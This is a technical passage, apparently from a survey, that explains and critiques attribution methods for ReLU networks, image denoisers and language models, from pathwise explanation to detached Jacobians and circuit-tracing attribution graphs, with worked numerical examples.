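### Choosing units layer by layer

Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, choose a separate set of units to keep for each image and class. They call any connected set of hidden units a "path". A one-way path has at most one unit per layer, while a multi-way path can have several. A complete path has at least one unit in every hidden layer, and an incomplete path misses some layers. In the small network, {u1, v1} is one-way and complete, {u1, v1, v2} is multi-way and complete, and {v1} is incomplete.

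Every complete path has its own linear model. For a one-way path, the coefficients are the usual path values, and the constant comes from the bias of its first-layer unit. The model of a multi-way path is the sum of the models of all the one-way complete paths inside it, and is zero unless all the path's units are open. Biases in later layers belong to no path, so one has to add them separately. With all four units at A, for example, the model is 2 x2 - 1, and the biases of v2 and the output add the missing 1.

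The selection algorithm starts at the last hidden layer and works backward. It has three settings: the depth (how many layers it selects from), the width (the maximum number of units per layer) and a threshold. In each layer, it does the following:

1. It calculates each unit's contribution to every class score, counting only routes through units it has already selected in later layers.
2. It applies a softmax across the classes, which turns these contributions into an importance between 0 and 1 for the target class.
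3. It keeps the most important units, up to the width, if their importance exceeds the threshold. Lim and colleagues set the threshold to 1 divided by the number of classes.

Below the selected layers, the method uses all open units, as in the ordinary local affine map.

To run the algorithm at A, we can treat y as the score for a positive class and -y as the score for a negative one. The threshold is then 0.5, and a unit passes if its contribution is positive. With a depth and width of 2, both v units pass, contributing 2 and 1. In the first layer, u1 contributes 3 and passes, while u2 contributes -2 and fails. The algorithm therefore keeps exactly the paths through u1 and assigns 2 to x1 and 1 to x2.

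With a width of 1, it keeps only v1 and then u1, and the contributions rise to 4 and 2. They total 6, three times the output, so completeness fails. The size of the error depends on the width, which the user chooses. Liu and colleagues found that choosing units layer by layer can also miss strong paths.

### A worked example with a mixed message

Lim and colleagues argue that the full formula can give a mixed message, and illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. The two units in the first layer have the summed inputs -x1 + x2 and x1 + x2 - 4. The summed input of the unit in the second layer is the first unit's activation minus the second's, plus 2. The output is the second-layer activation minus 1. At the input (1, 4), the first-layer activations are 3 and 1, the second-layer activation is 4, and the output is 3.

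The path through the first unit has the model -x1 + x2, and the path through the second has -x1 - x2 + 4. Lim and colleagues add the remaining biases, which total 1, to each model and state that the first path then predicts the positive class and the second the negative class. At the input (1, 4), the first path gives 4, but the second gives -1 - 4 + 4 + 1 = 0, which lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. Changing x1 from 1 to 1.1 would make the second path's output negative and correct the example.

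The printed importances also contain a mistake. For a contribution s, the displayed formula is e^s / (e^s + e^-s), but the printed numbers are values of the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^-s).

| Unit | Contribution | Printed importance | Value of the displayed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer | 4 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| First layer, first unit | 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| First layer, second unit | -1 | 0.269 | 0.119 |

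The selection is the same either way, because both versions put the same units above 0.5.

More seriously, Lim and colleagues conclude that x2 supports the positive class, although x2 has no effect in this region, where the network computes 5 - 2 x1. They base this conclusion on the first path's model, which they prefer because it is consistent with the predicted class. Raising x2 from 4 to 5 increases both first-layer activations by 1, but these increases cancel in the output, which stays at 3, so the mixed message was correct.

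The method is more useful for separating things that the full sum merges. Starting from each unit in the last selected layer separately gives one map per unit. In a photograph of a fox, one map highlights the eyes and another an ear. In an image with two huskies, each dog gets its own map. When the network misclassified a mantis as a prison, the map for "prison" highlighted a background that resembles bars. These maps suggest what each unit responds to, and one could test the prison example by editing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

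### Insertion and deletion scores

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a photograph, so researchers often score maps by altering the image. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two such scores, insertion and deletion, in 2018. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels from highest attribution to lowest, recording the probability of the target class along the way. The score is the area under that curve, and higher is better. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order, and a lower area is better.

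Lim and colleagues used these scores to compare their method with six others on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 that distinguish ten ImageNet classes, and on a small network for CIFAR-10. The table shows five of the seven methods, with the insertion score before the slash and the deletion score after it.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.883 / 0.215 | 0.689 / 0.180 | 0.742 / 0.142 |
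| Integrated Gradients | 0.926 / 0.176 | 0.713 / 0.172 | 0.790 / 0.148 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.924 / 0.168 | 0.704 / 0.181 | 0.772 / 0.163 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.928 / 0.438 | 0.762 / 0.246 | 0.683 / 0.396 |
| Pathwise Explanation | 0.936 / 0.179 | 0.805 / 0.179 | 0.833 / 0.239 |

Pathwise Explanation has the best insertion score on all three networks, but never the best deletion score. On VGG-16, its lead in insertion is only 0.008, and the comparison has no error bars. The scores also vary with width and depth, and the results table doesn't list the settings used. On the CIFAR-10 network, gradient times input has a much better deletion score, even though it uses all the paths.

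Like the test Grabska-Barwińska used for heat maps, both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, not on whether its contributions add up to the output.

Inserting the two inputs of A into the small network shows that the scores also depend on the reference image. x2 ranks first in the full sum, but x1 ranks first when counting only the paths through u1.

| Reference | Outputs when inserting x1 first | Outputs when inserting x2 first | Better ranking |
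|---|---|---|---|
| B = (0, 1.5) | 2.5, 3, 2 | 2.5, 2, 2 | x1 first |
| (-0.2, 0.6) | 1.2, 1.2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8, 2 | x2 first |
| (0, 0) | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | Tie |

The partly restored inputs can lie in other regions, where the local formula at A doesn't apply. A high insertion score therefore shows that the network responds to the top-ranked pixels in images edited this way, but not that the kept paths produced the original output.

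Some of the algorithm's advantage in insertion scores may also come from comparing classes rather than from selecting paths. The algorithm selects units that favour the target class over the others, whereas gradient times input explains only the target's score. Insertion measures a probability, which depends on the scores of all the classes. Applying gradient times input to the difference between class scores would test this explanation.

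*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the scores directly by training separate masking networks to rank features so that the areas under the insertion and deletion curves improve. Such a network can score well on these curves without following any of the classifier's paths.

### Masks learnt for each image

Pathwise Explanation either keeps a unit or drops it. Ruiz and colleagues developed a more gradual method, Disentangled Masked Backpropagation, which divides the local linear map into positive, negative and nuisance parts. Each hidden unit gets a number σ between 0 and 1. One backward pass multiplies the signal at every unit by σ to give the positive part, and another multiplies it by 1 - σ to give the negative part. The nuisance part is the remainder.

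These factors multiply along a path. A path through two units with σ = 0.9 and σ = 0.8 has weight 0.72 in the positive part, 0.02 in the negative part, and the remaining 0.26 in the nuisance part. The nuisance part therefore contains paths through units with conflicting or undecided masks.

The method learns the masks separately for each image and target class, by gradient descent on

negative total - positive total + |nuisance total|.

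This takes 200 steps, or about 20 seconds per image on the GPU that Ruiz and colleagues used. The final map is the sum of the positive and negative parts and leaves out the nuisance part. All three parts, including their bias terms, still add up to the output, but the map alone usually doesn't.

The objective only pushes the total of the nuisance part towards zero, and large contributions that cancel can also give a total of zero. Ruiz and colleagues nevertheless describe the nuisance part as information that has no effect on the output. Suppose σ is 1 for u1 and v2, 0 for u2 and 0.8 for v1. The table shows how these values divide the contributions at A, leaving out the output bias.

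| Part | x1 | x2 | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Negative | -0.8 | 0.4 | -0.4 | -0.8 |
| Nuisance | -0.4 | 1 | -0.6 | 0 |
| Full sum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The map assigns 0.4 to x1 and 1 to x2. Half of x2's contribution goes to the nuisance part, although the penalty is zero. The objective is -4.6 with these masks and -3 with σ = 1 everywhere, which would give the full sum. Minimising the objective by gradient descent can therefore move the masks away from those that give the exact contributions.

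The masks greatly improved the insertion scores on ImageNet and on VOC2012, whose photographs often show several kinds of object. For ResNet-50 on VOC2012, they raised the score from 0.30 for the full sum to 0.61, while the best competing methods reached 0.51. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the masks reached 0.41, behind 0.43 for FullGrad and 0.48 for GradCAM, a coarser heat map built from the last convolutional layer. The nuisance penalty raised the score of ResNet-50 on a subset of ImageNet from 0.51 to 0.57. But for VGG-16 on VOC2012, a version that only maximised the positive total scored 0.62, compared with 0.57 for the full method.

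Ruiz and colleagues also tested whether negative contributions point to other objects. They inserted the lowest-ranked pixels first and recorded the probabilities of the other labelled classes in the image. The masks scored 0.16 with VGG-16, compared with 0.13 for the best competitor, but barely improved on the best competitor with ResNet-50 (0.22 compared with 0.21).

A further check replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, which should change any explanation of the trained network. The maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the maps before and after, while those from the learnt masks had correlations close to zero. For the learnt masks, this rules out the worst case, in which a map mainly traces the edges in the image. But masks that vary from one optimisation to the next would also give low correlations, so it would help to know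 how closely two separate optimisations agree on the same network.

### Attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes attribution as a game between two players who move through a network from the output to the inputs. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who proved that the output of a ReLU network is the value of such a game. The players, plus and minus, each try to maximise their own payoff minus the opponent's. In the simpler version, the Stopping Game, a turn at a unit works as follows:

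1. The player whose turn it is either stops, which ends the game with no further payoff, or continues.
2. If the player continues, a positive bias is paid to that player and the size of a negative bias to the opponent.
3. The game moves to a random unit in the layer below, with a probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent.
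4. At an input, a positive value is paid to the player whose turn it is, and the size of a negative value to the opponent.

Later payoffs are multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights into each unit on the route, which undoes the division needed to turn weights into probabilities. The expected advantage of continuing at a unit then equals its summed input. A player should therefore continue if this input is positive and stop if it is negative, which is the rule for the unit's gate.

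At A, all gates are open and no walk stops. The route from the output through v1 and u2 to x2 has probability 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6. Multiplying this by the factors along the route, which are 3, 2 and 2, gives 12 · 1/6 = 2, the absolute value of the path. The route contains two negative weights, so the sign flips twice and ends up positive.

Adding up the routes gives x1 a weight of 3 when plus has the last turn and 3 when minus does. For x2, the weights are 4 and 2. The differences, 0 and 2, are exactly the entries of the Jacobian, and *Playing the Network Backward* proves that this holds for every ReLU network. This version of the game loses nothing and keeps the supporting and opposing paths separate, which shows that x1 has strong effects that cancel.

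### From the game to relevance propagation

In the second version, the Routing Game, the players choose where to go. A move's probability depends on how much the lower unit adds to the current unit's sum, not on the weight alone. Positive and negative terms form separate streams. The resulting distribution over routes reproduces a family of relevance rules called αβ-LRP. Unlike epsilon-LRP, which treats positive and negative terms alike, an αβ rule divides α times a unit's relevance among its positive terms and -β times its relevance among its negative terms, where α - β = 1.

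With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive terms count. *Playing the Network Backward* equates this rule with an earlier method from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). In that method, a signal moves randomly down through the network and never moves to a unit with zero activation. The table compares the rules at A, without the small stabilising term that implementations usually add to the denominators.

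| Rule | x1 | x2 | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3.56 | 4 | -1.56 | 6 |

With α = 1 and β = 0, completeness still holds if we include the biases, because the rule divides all of each unit's relevance among the positive terms. But it reverses the ranking of the inputs and gives x1 most of the credit, even though x1 has a coefficient of zero. A rule can therefore produce the correct total without weighting the paths as the network does.

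With α = 2 and β = 1, the attributions do not sum to the output. *Playing the Network Backward* gives α - β = 1 as the condition for them to do so, but equality also requires every unit with relevance to have both positive and negative terms. At A, both terms of u1 are positive, so the rule passes on twice the unit's relevance, with no negative terms to offset the excess. This should be less common in large networks, where most units have many terms of both signs. The stabilising term also absorbs some relevance.

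Changing how the players behave in the game is an easy way to create new rules. One setting, the temperature, controls how strongly they prefer the largest terms. The terms of u1 at A are 2 and 1, so at the standard temperature of 1 the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. At a temperature of 0.5 the terms are squared first, so the probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. Other settings make players avoid units whose sums are sensitive to noise in the input.

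The paper tested these settings on 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, with its attention weights held fixed, the version chosen for localisation put 71% of the attribution inside the object, compared with 64% for the best existing method. On VGG-16, the figures were 69% and 61%. However, existing relevance rules did better on a test of how fast the class score falls when the highest-ranked pixels are changed. Lowering the temperature concentrates the map on the object, but the network may also have used the background.

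The distribution over routes can also show differences that a heat map does not. After all the weights of ViT-B/16 were replaced with random numbers, the map from the Routing Game with its standard settings still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original map, the highest of all the methods tested, but the distribution over routes had changed about as much as it would for a completely random model. Similar maps can therefore come from very different calculations, which also makes the map itself a poor explanation of what the network learnt.

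The forward pass determines where the players stop, but researchers choose the rules of the game. For example, at a skip connection, the game sends half of the routes through each branch. A different split would change the contributions in the Routing Game but not in the Stopping Game. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore states that the architecture does not single out one correct game.

### Soft gates in the backward pass

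The players in the game can also make mistakes. If random noise obscures the advantage of continuing, a player may continue at a closed unit or stop at an open one. The gate then becomes the probability of continuing, a number between 0 and 1. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, use these gates in a method known as soft or excitation pullbacks.

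Softening the gates only in the backward pass leaves the predictions unchanged. A smooth function such as Φ(z/τ) replaces the gate of each ReLU, where z is the summed input, Φ is the normal distribution function used in the GELU, and the temperature τ controls the softening. Satkiewicz and colleagues use τ = 0.6 for ReLUs and soften max-pooling in a similar way. Every path then counts to some degree, with a weight equal to the product of its soft gates. These weights depend only on the summed inputs and the temperature, not on the target class or a learning procedure.

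At B, the hard gates give the coefficients (1, 1), while soft gates with τ = 0.6 give (0.94, 1.42). The closed unit u2, with a sum of -0.5, has a gate value of 0.20, and the open unit v2, with a sum of 0.5, has a gate value of 0.80. This mixes in some of the behaviour of the neighbouring regions, where the coefficients are (0, 2) and (2, 2). Soft gates also break completeness. At A, for example, the contributions and bias terms add up to 1.86 instead of 2.

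Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the soft gate as an average. If the summed input varies around its current value with a normal distribution, Φ(z/τ) is the share of nearby inputs for which the gate is open. Multiplying these shares along a path is valid only if the gates also vary independently. They generally don't, because units in the same network respond to the same inputs, so the soft map only approximates the average Jacobian nearby.

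They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, VGG-11 and an image transformer. They replaced the gradient with the soft version in four gradient-based procedures and compared the results on five measures. Of the 60 comparisons, 46 showed a statistically supported improvement and seven showed a deterioration. The table gives the averages for ResNet-50 on four of the measures, with the gradient first and the soft version second.

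| Procedure | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One backward pass | 83.3, 6.0 | 0.63, 0.75 | 0.24, 0.39 | 0.95, 0.12 |
| Average over noisy inputs | 66.9, 8.1 | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.64, 0.22 |
| Average over noisy inputs and weights | 58.5, 10.1 | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.86, 0.36 |
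| Five steps of ascent | 29.5, 5.4 | 0.58, 0.73 | 0.28, 0.38 | 1.27, 0.24 |

Infidelity is the squared error in a map's predictions of how the output changes when the image changes. Focus measures how much of the attribution falls on the target class in a mosaic of several photographs. Faithfulness correlation compares the summed attribution of altered patches with the change in the output. Maximum sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly.

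Soft gates consistently improve infidelity, focus and sensitivity. They also greatly improve faithfulness correlation when the procedure uses a single backward pass, but not when it already averages over noisy copies. This suggests that much of the gain in faithfulness correlation comes from smoothing, which other methods can also provide. Soft gates have the advantage of needing only one backward pass.

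Smoothing an explanation can also hide abrupt changes in a network's output near an image. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) points out that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. It argues that smoothing methods in effect explain a substitute model, and it calls the resulting loss of faithfulness the "explanation gap".

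Satkiewicz and colleagues change an image in small steps along the soft direction for a chosen class, recalculating the direction after each step. With ordinary gradients, the changes mostly look like noise. With soft gates, ten steps towards "ostrich" add recognisable necks, eyes, beaks and feathers to photographs that contain no ostriches. This is good evidence that the soft direction captures visual features the network associates with the class. But because the added features were not in the original photographs, they show what would raise the class score, not which parts of a photograph produced its original score.

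## Language models and other networks that are not piecewise linear

Most language models are not affine on any region, because they use smooth activations, attention and layer normalisation. Holding the input-dependent factors at their values for a given input still gives a linear map that reproduces the model's output at that input. This frozen map resembles the affine formula of a region in a piecewise-linear network, but it is generally not the Jacobian, and different frozen maps can reproduce the same output.

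### Freezing a smooth unit

The ReLU multiplies its summed input by a gate. We can write any activation function f in the same form,

f(z) = q(z) · z, where q(z) = f(z)/z.

For the GELU, q is Φ(z). For Swish, another activation common in language models, q is the sigmoid of z, which also rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Holding q at its current value makes the unit multiply z by a constant, which gives the correct output at the current input.

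The derivative of f is q(z) + z · q'(z). In a ReLU, q is constant on either side of zero, so the second term vanishes and the frozen slope equals the derivative. In a smooth unit, the second term is usually nonzero, and freezing q leaves it out.

For f(x) = x · x at x = 2, freezing one factor at 2 gives the map 2x, which reproduces the output, 4. The derivative is also 4, so multiplying it by the input gives 8. But the derivative is better at predicting the effect of small changes. Raising x to 2.1 raises the output to 4.41, compared with predictions of 4.4 from the derivative and 4.2 from the frozen map. On a graph, the frozen map is the line from the origin through the current point, while the derivative is the slope of the curve at that point.

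The two slopes can have opposite signs. At z = -1, the GELU has a frozen slope of 0.16 and a derivative of -0.08, so a small increase in z lowers the GELU's output but raises the frozen map's output.

This also happens in the small network if GELUs replace its four ReLUs, which changes the output at A = (2, 1) from 2 to 1.57. The table compares the frozen map with the derivatives. Its bias column gives the sum of the biases, each multiplied by its coefficient.

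| | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Bias terms | Total at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen map | 0.02 | 1.72 | -0.19 | 1.57 |
| Derivatives | -0.08 | 2.33 | -0.06 | 2.11 |

Only the frozen map adds up to the output, but it has the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in x1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation and the construction behind the knowledge matrix already use the quotient f(z)/z in place of the derivative. Armenta explains that the knowledge matrix construction reproduces the output for any activation function, provided that no summed input is exactly zero. The result that it equals gradient times input plus a bias column applies to networks with locally constant slopes, such as ReLU networks.

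### More than one frozen map

If a function has one input and that input isn't zero, only one coefficient can reproduce the output. With two or more inputs, infinitely many choices of coefficients can. For example, the product x1 · x2 is 2 at A, and we can hold either factor fixed and use its value as the coefficient of the other, or average the two results.

| Choice | Coefficients | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
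|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze x1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Freeze x2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Average | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three are exact at A, but they assign responsibility to the inputs in completely different ways. The derivatives, (1, 2), treat both factors as variable and give contributions of 2 and 2, which sum to twice the output.

Many language models contain units of this kind. The SwiGLU unit, used in the Llama 3 models, multiplies Swish(w · x) by z · x, where w and z are separate learnt weight vectors. If w · x = 2 and z · x = 3, then Swish(2) is 1.76 and the output is 5.28. Freezing the Swish factor gives the coefficients 1.76 · z, while freezing z · x and the sigmoid inside Swish gives 2.64 · w. Both reproduce the output of 5.28, but w and z can point in quite different directions after training.

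More generally, reproducing an output at one input imposes a single equation on the map's coefficients, however many there are. For a nonzero input, multiplying the input by the output and dividing by the input's squared length always gives a solution. For the output 2 at A, this gives (0.8, 0.4), whatever function produced the 2. So an exact reconstruction confirms that the software is working, but it doesn't show whether the frozen factors were well chosen. In a ReLU network, the affine formula must also give the correct output at all nearby inputs, which only one affine function can do.

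### Bias-free image denoisers

The use of such maps for language models grew out of work on image denoising, which required no freezing. A denoiser estimates a clean image from a noisy image y, which is the clean image plus random noise with standard deviation σ. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) removed every additive constant from ReLU denoisers, including those in batch normalisation. The constant c in the local formula is then zero, so the output is exactly Jy, the Jacobian times the input.

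Mohan and colleagues first aimed to improve denoising. Ordinary denoisers failed at noise levels outside their training range. When the researchers split these networks' outputs into Jy and c, they found that c was small within the training range but grew sharply beyond it. Bias-free versions of four architectures continued to work beyond that range. One of them, trained with σ no higher than 10 on images with pixel values from 0 to 255, performed well at σ = 90. The researchers claim that biases prevent this generalization, but they don't claim to have fully explained why bias-free networks achieve it.

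Each row of J shows how one output pixel depends on the noisy pixels. The rows are local averages whose weights sum to one, though some are negative. In uniform areas, the averages cover a wide neighbourhood, and near an edge they avoid mixing pixels from the two sides. When the noise increases, they cover more pixels. The networks learnt from examples the same behaviour that engineers had earlier designed into filters by hand.

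Mohan and colleagues also applied the singular value decomposition, which writes the output as

Jy = s1 (V1 · y) U1 + s2 (V2 · y) U2 + ...

Each term takes the input's component along a direction V, multiplies it by a singular value s, and adds the result to the output along a direction U. On image patches of 1,600 pixels, most singular values were close to zero, and for the others U and V were nearly the same. The network therefore roughly projects the image onto a small set of directions, which look like features of that image, and discards the rest.

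They measured the size of this set by d, the sum of the squared singular values, which fell approximately in proportion to 1/σ. This explains why the squared error grows approximately in proportion to σ, since the noise that passes through J has a total variance of σ² · d. Doubling σ then roughly doubles the squared error, which would quadruple if the set of directions were fixed. The calculation assumes that the clean image passes through almost unchanged, and they confirmed by measurement that the image lies almost entirely within the retained directions.

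Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, connect J to the statistics of images. For the denoiser with the lowest possible mean squared error, they show that

J = (covariance of the clean image, given the noisy one) / σ².

If a single pixel's clean value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, and the noise has variance 1, the best estimate of the clean value from the noisy value y is 0.8 · y. The variance of the clean value given y is also 0.8, as the formula requires. In a whole image, the denoiser preserves variation in directions where plausible clean images differ and suppresses it in the others.

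Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 faces. The networks learnt almost the same function, so their local maps depended little on which faces were used. The directions in these maps were wave-like patterns that follow contours and fill uniform areas. Similar patterns appeared even in networks trained on artificial images for which other directions would have been better. The local map therefore depends on the architecture and training method as well as the images.

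The link to covariance concerns derivatives. It can be combined with the exact reconstruction in a bias-free ReLU network because J both reproduces the output and gives the effect of small input changes. A frozen map that isn't a Jacobian reproduces the output but doesn't give the effect of those changes.

Piecewise linearity is sufficient but not necessary for this combination. It is enough that scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number, as in the derivation of FullGrad. The length of a vector has this property but is not piecewise linear. At (3, 4) its derivatives are 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 4 = 5, which is the length. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) builds on this scaling argument for a denoiser made of ConvNeXt blocks, a more recent convolutional design.

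Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local", because a small change to the image switches gates and produces a different J.

### Paths through attention layers

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by a vector called its embedding. In a transformer, every layer adds its results to these vectors. An attention head computes a second vector, the value, for each token. It then outputs a weighted average of the values, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match.

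In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analysed small transformers with attention layers but no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the feedforward blocks that contain a transformer's activation functions. They held the attention weights fixed, which makes every head a linear map. The output is then a sum over paths, because a signal can pass through one of the heads at each layer or skip the layer. With two layers of 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two heads. The direct path contributes a prediction of the next token based on the current token alone.

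Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.75 and another a weight of 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8 (single numbers, for simplicity). The output is 5, with contributions of 3 and 2. If a change to the second word leaves its value at 8 but makes both weights 0.5, the output rises to 6. The frozen map predicts no change because its weights are fixed.

This omission matters for the best-known mechanism found in these models, the induction head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To do this, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each position. The induction head's attention weights depend on this information, so the earlier head acts mainly through those weights. A sum over paths with fixed attention weights describes how the induction head copies a token but not how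 it finds the token to copy, and Elhage and colleagues analysed the attention weights separately.

MLPs are another obstacle. In the discussion of *The residual expansion*, an online post that writes a transformer's output as a sum over paths, a reader objects that a nonlinear block doesn't allow this decomposition. If two paths each bring 1 to a unit that squares its input, the unit outputs 4, but squaring the two signals separately and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2. Freezing the unit's slope at 2 makes each path contribute 2, which gives the correct total, but each path's share then depends on a slope determined by both paths.

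### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended freezing to complete language models. Software for training neural networks has an operation called "detach", which uses a number normally in the forward pass but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. Golden detaches three kinds of terms:

- In normalisation, the denominator, which depends on the size of the token's vector.
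- In the activation functions, the nonlinear factor. For SwiGLU this is the whole factor Swish(w · x), and for the GELU it is the quotient.
- In attention, the weights that come out of the softmax.

The remaining computation is linear in the embeddings, and these models have no biases in their linear layers. Automatic differentiation then returns one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the final vector, from which the model calculates the scores of all possible next tokens. Golden calls this set of matrices the detached Jacobian.

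In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 entries, so for a prompt of eight tokens, every entry of the output has 24,576 coefficients. The reconstruction gives one equation for these coefficients, and the choice of which terms to detach determines which of the equation's many solutions is used.

Normalisation shows why the ordinary Jacobian times the input doesn't reproduce the output. RMSNorm, the usual form in these models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (1, 7) this is 5, so the output is (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the vector doesn't change the output, so the derivatives along the vector's own direction are zero, and the Jacobian times the input is zero too. The frozen map holds the divisor at 5, so it reproduces the output but is badly wrong about changes. If the second entry rises from 7 to 8, the frozen map gives a rise of 0.2 in the second output,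 but the actual rise is about 0.003. It gives no change in the first output, which actually falls from 0.2 to about 0.175.

Golden tested six model families (Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2). The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error of the reconstruction was about 10^-6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 10^-3 in 16-bit arithmetic. A revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), used 64-bit arithmetic on models of up to 14 billion parameters and brought the error below 10^-13. Because the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it comes from rounding, and the reconstruction is as exact as the algebra implies.

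Computing the matrices is feasible for short prompts. For eight tokens, it took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds with Qwen 3 14B. An approximate method that finds only the largest singular values can handle up to 100 tokens, or more than 400 if one singular vector per token is enough.

### What the singular vectors contain

Golden applied the singular value decomposition to each token's matrix, as Mohan and colleagues had done for denoisers. Golden used the stable rank to measure how strongly the largest singular value dominates. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one, so singular values of 10 and 1 give 101/100 = 1.01. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

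Golden infers that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire computation. A low stable rank doesn't establish this, because a term's share of the output also depends on how much of the input lies along its right singular vector, V. If the singular values are 10 and 1, but the input has a component of 0.01 along V1 and 1 along V2, the first term contributes 0.1 and the second contributes 1. A direct test would drop the smaller terms and check whether the model still predicts the same token.

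Golden interprets a singular vector by listing the tokens whose vectors are most similar to it. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The U vectors, on the output side, decode to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The V vectors, on the input side, decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to the prompt. U and V differ substantially, unlike in denoisers. This makes sense because the language model turns a text into a prediction of what follows it.

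The result for U is expected if one term supplies most of the output. That term's U then points in nearly the same direction as the output, which decodes to the predicted token by definition, so U must decode to that token too.

The results for intermediate layers follow less directly. In Qwen 3 14B, the decoded words become intelligible only in the later layers. By layer 25 they include "bridge", "exit" and "highway", and the predicted word, "only", becomes prominent later still. But it is easy to find meaning in such lists. One vector in the last layer shown decodes to "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa", which Golden describes as locations with notable bridges, a description that would fit almost any place.

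Golden also compared Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen 3 4B on the 100 phrases. For 38 of them, Qwen's secondary vectors decoded to related words in other languages, mainly Chinese. After "The broken", for instance, they included the Chinese words for "vase" and "window". Golden concludes that Qwen draws on concepts shared between languages. The lists are consistent with that, but Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, so some could appear by chance. A comparison with unrelated phrases would show how often this happens.

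### Using a frozen map on another input

In a small experiment, Golden used detached Jacobians to steer the text that language models generate. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". Golden then multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by this Jacobian and mixed the result into the prompt's activations at the same layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B, asked to continue a sentence about a trip to New York, wrote about a made-up Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

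Golden takes this as evidence that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic content. But if one singular value dominates a map, the map turns almost every input into a multiple of the same left singular vector. Mixing in the map's output is then similar to adding a fixed vector, a well-known way to steer language models. To show that the map does more than the fixed vector, one would have to compare the two.

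The steering formula also applies the map to inputs other than the one where it is exact. Golden states that the detached Jacobian holds only at the embeddings it was computed for, and that a short distance away it would be "extremely different". The revised version therefore calls the models "pointwise linear" instead of locally linear. Golden adds that nearby points matter less for language models, because real inputs are always sequences of whole tokens and never fall between them. That is true, but changing a word, such as "Marin" to "Oakland", still changes the attention weights, denominators and activation factors, so the matrices have to be recomputed.

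### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze fewer of the nonlinear parts. They replace the MLPs with features, which are units that often respond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They train the features to reproduce the original MLP outputs with only a few active at a time.

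To analyse a prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their actual values. They also add a correction at each layer and token, equal to the part of the MLP output that the features fail to reproduce. The resulting model gives exactly the original output for that prompt. All routes from one feature to the next are linear, because the only remaining nonlinearities are the features' own activation functions. The direct effect of one feature on another is therefore

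(activation of the first feature) · (sum of the weights along all linear routes to the second).

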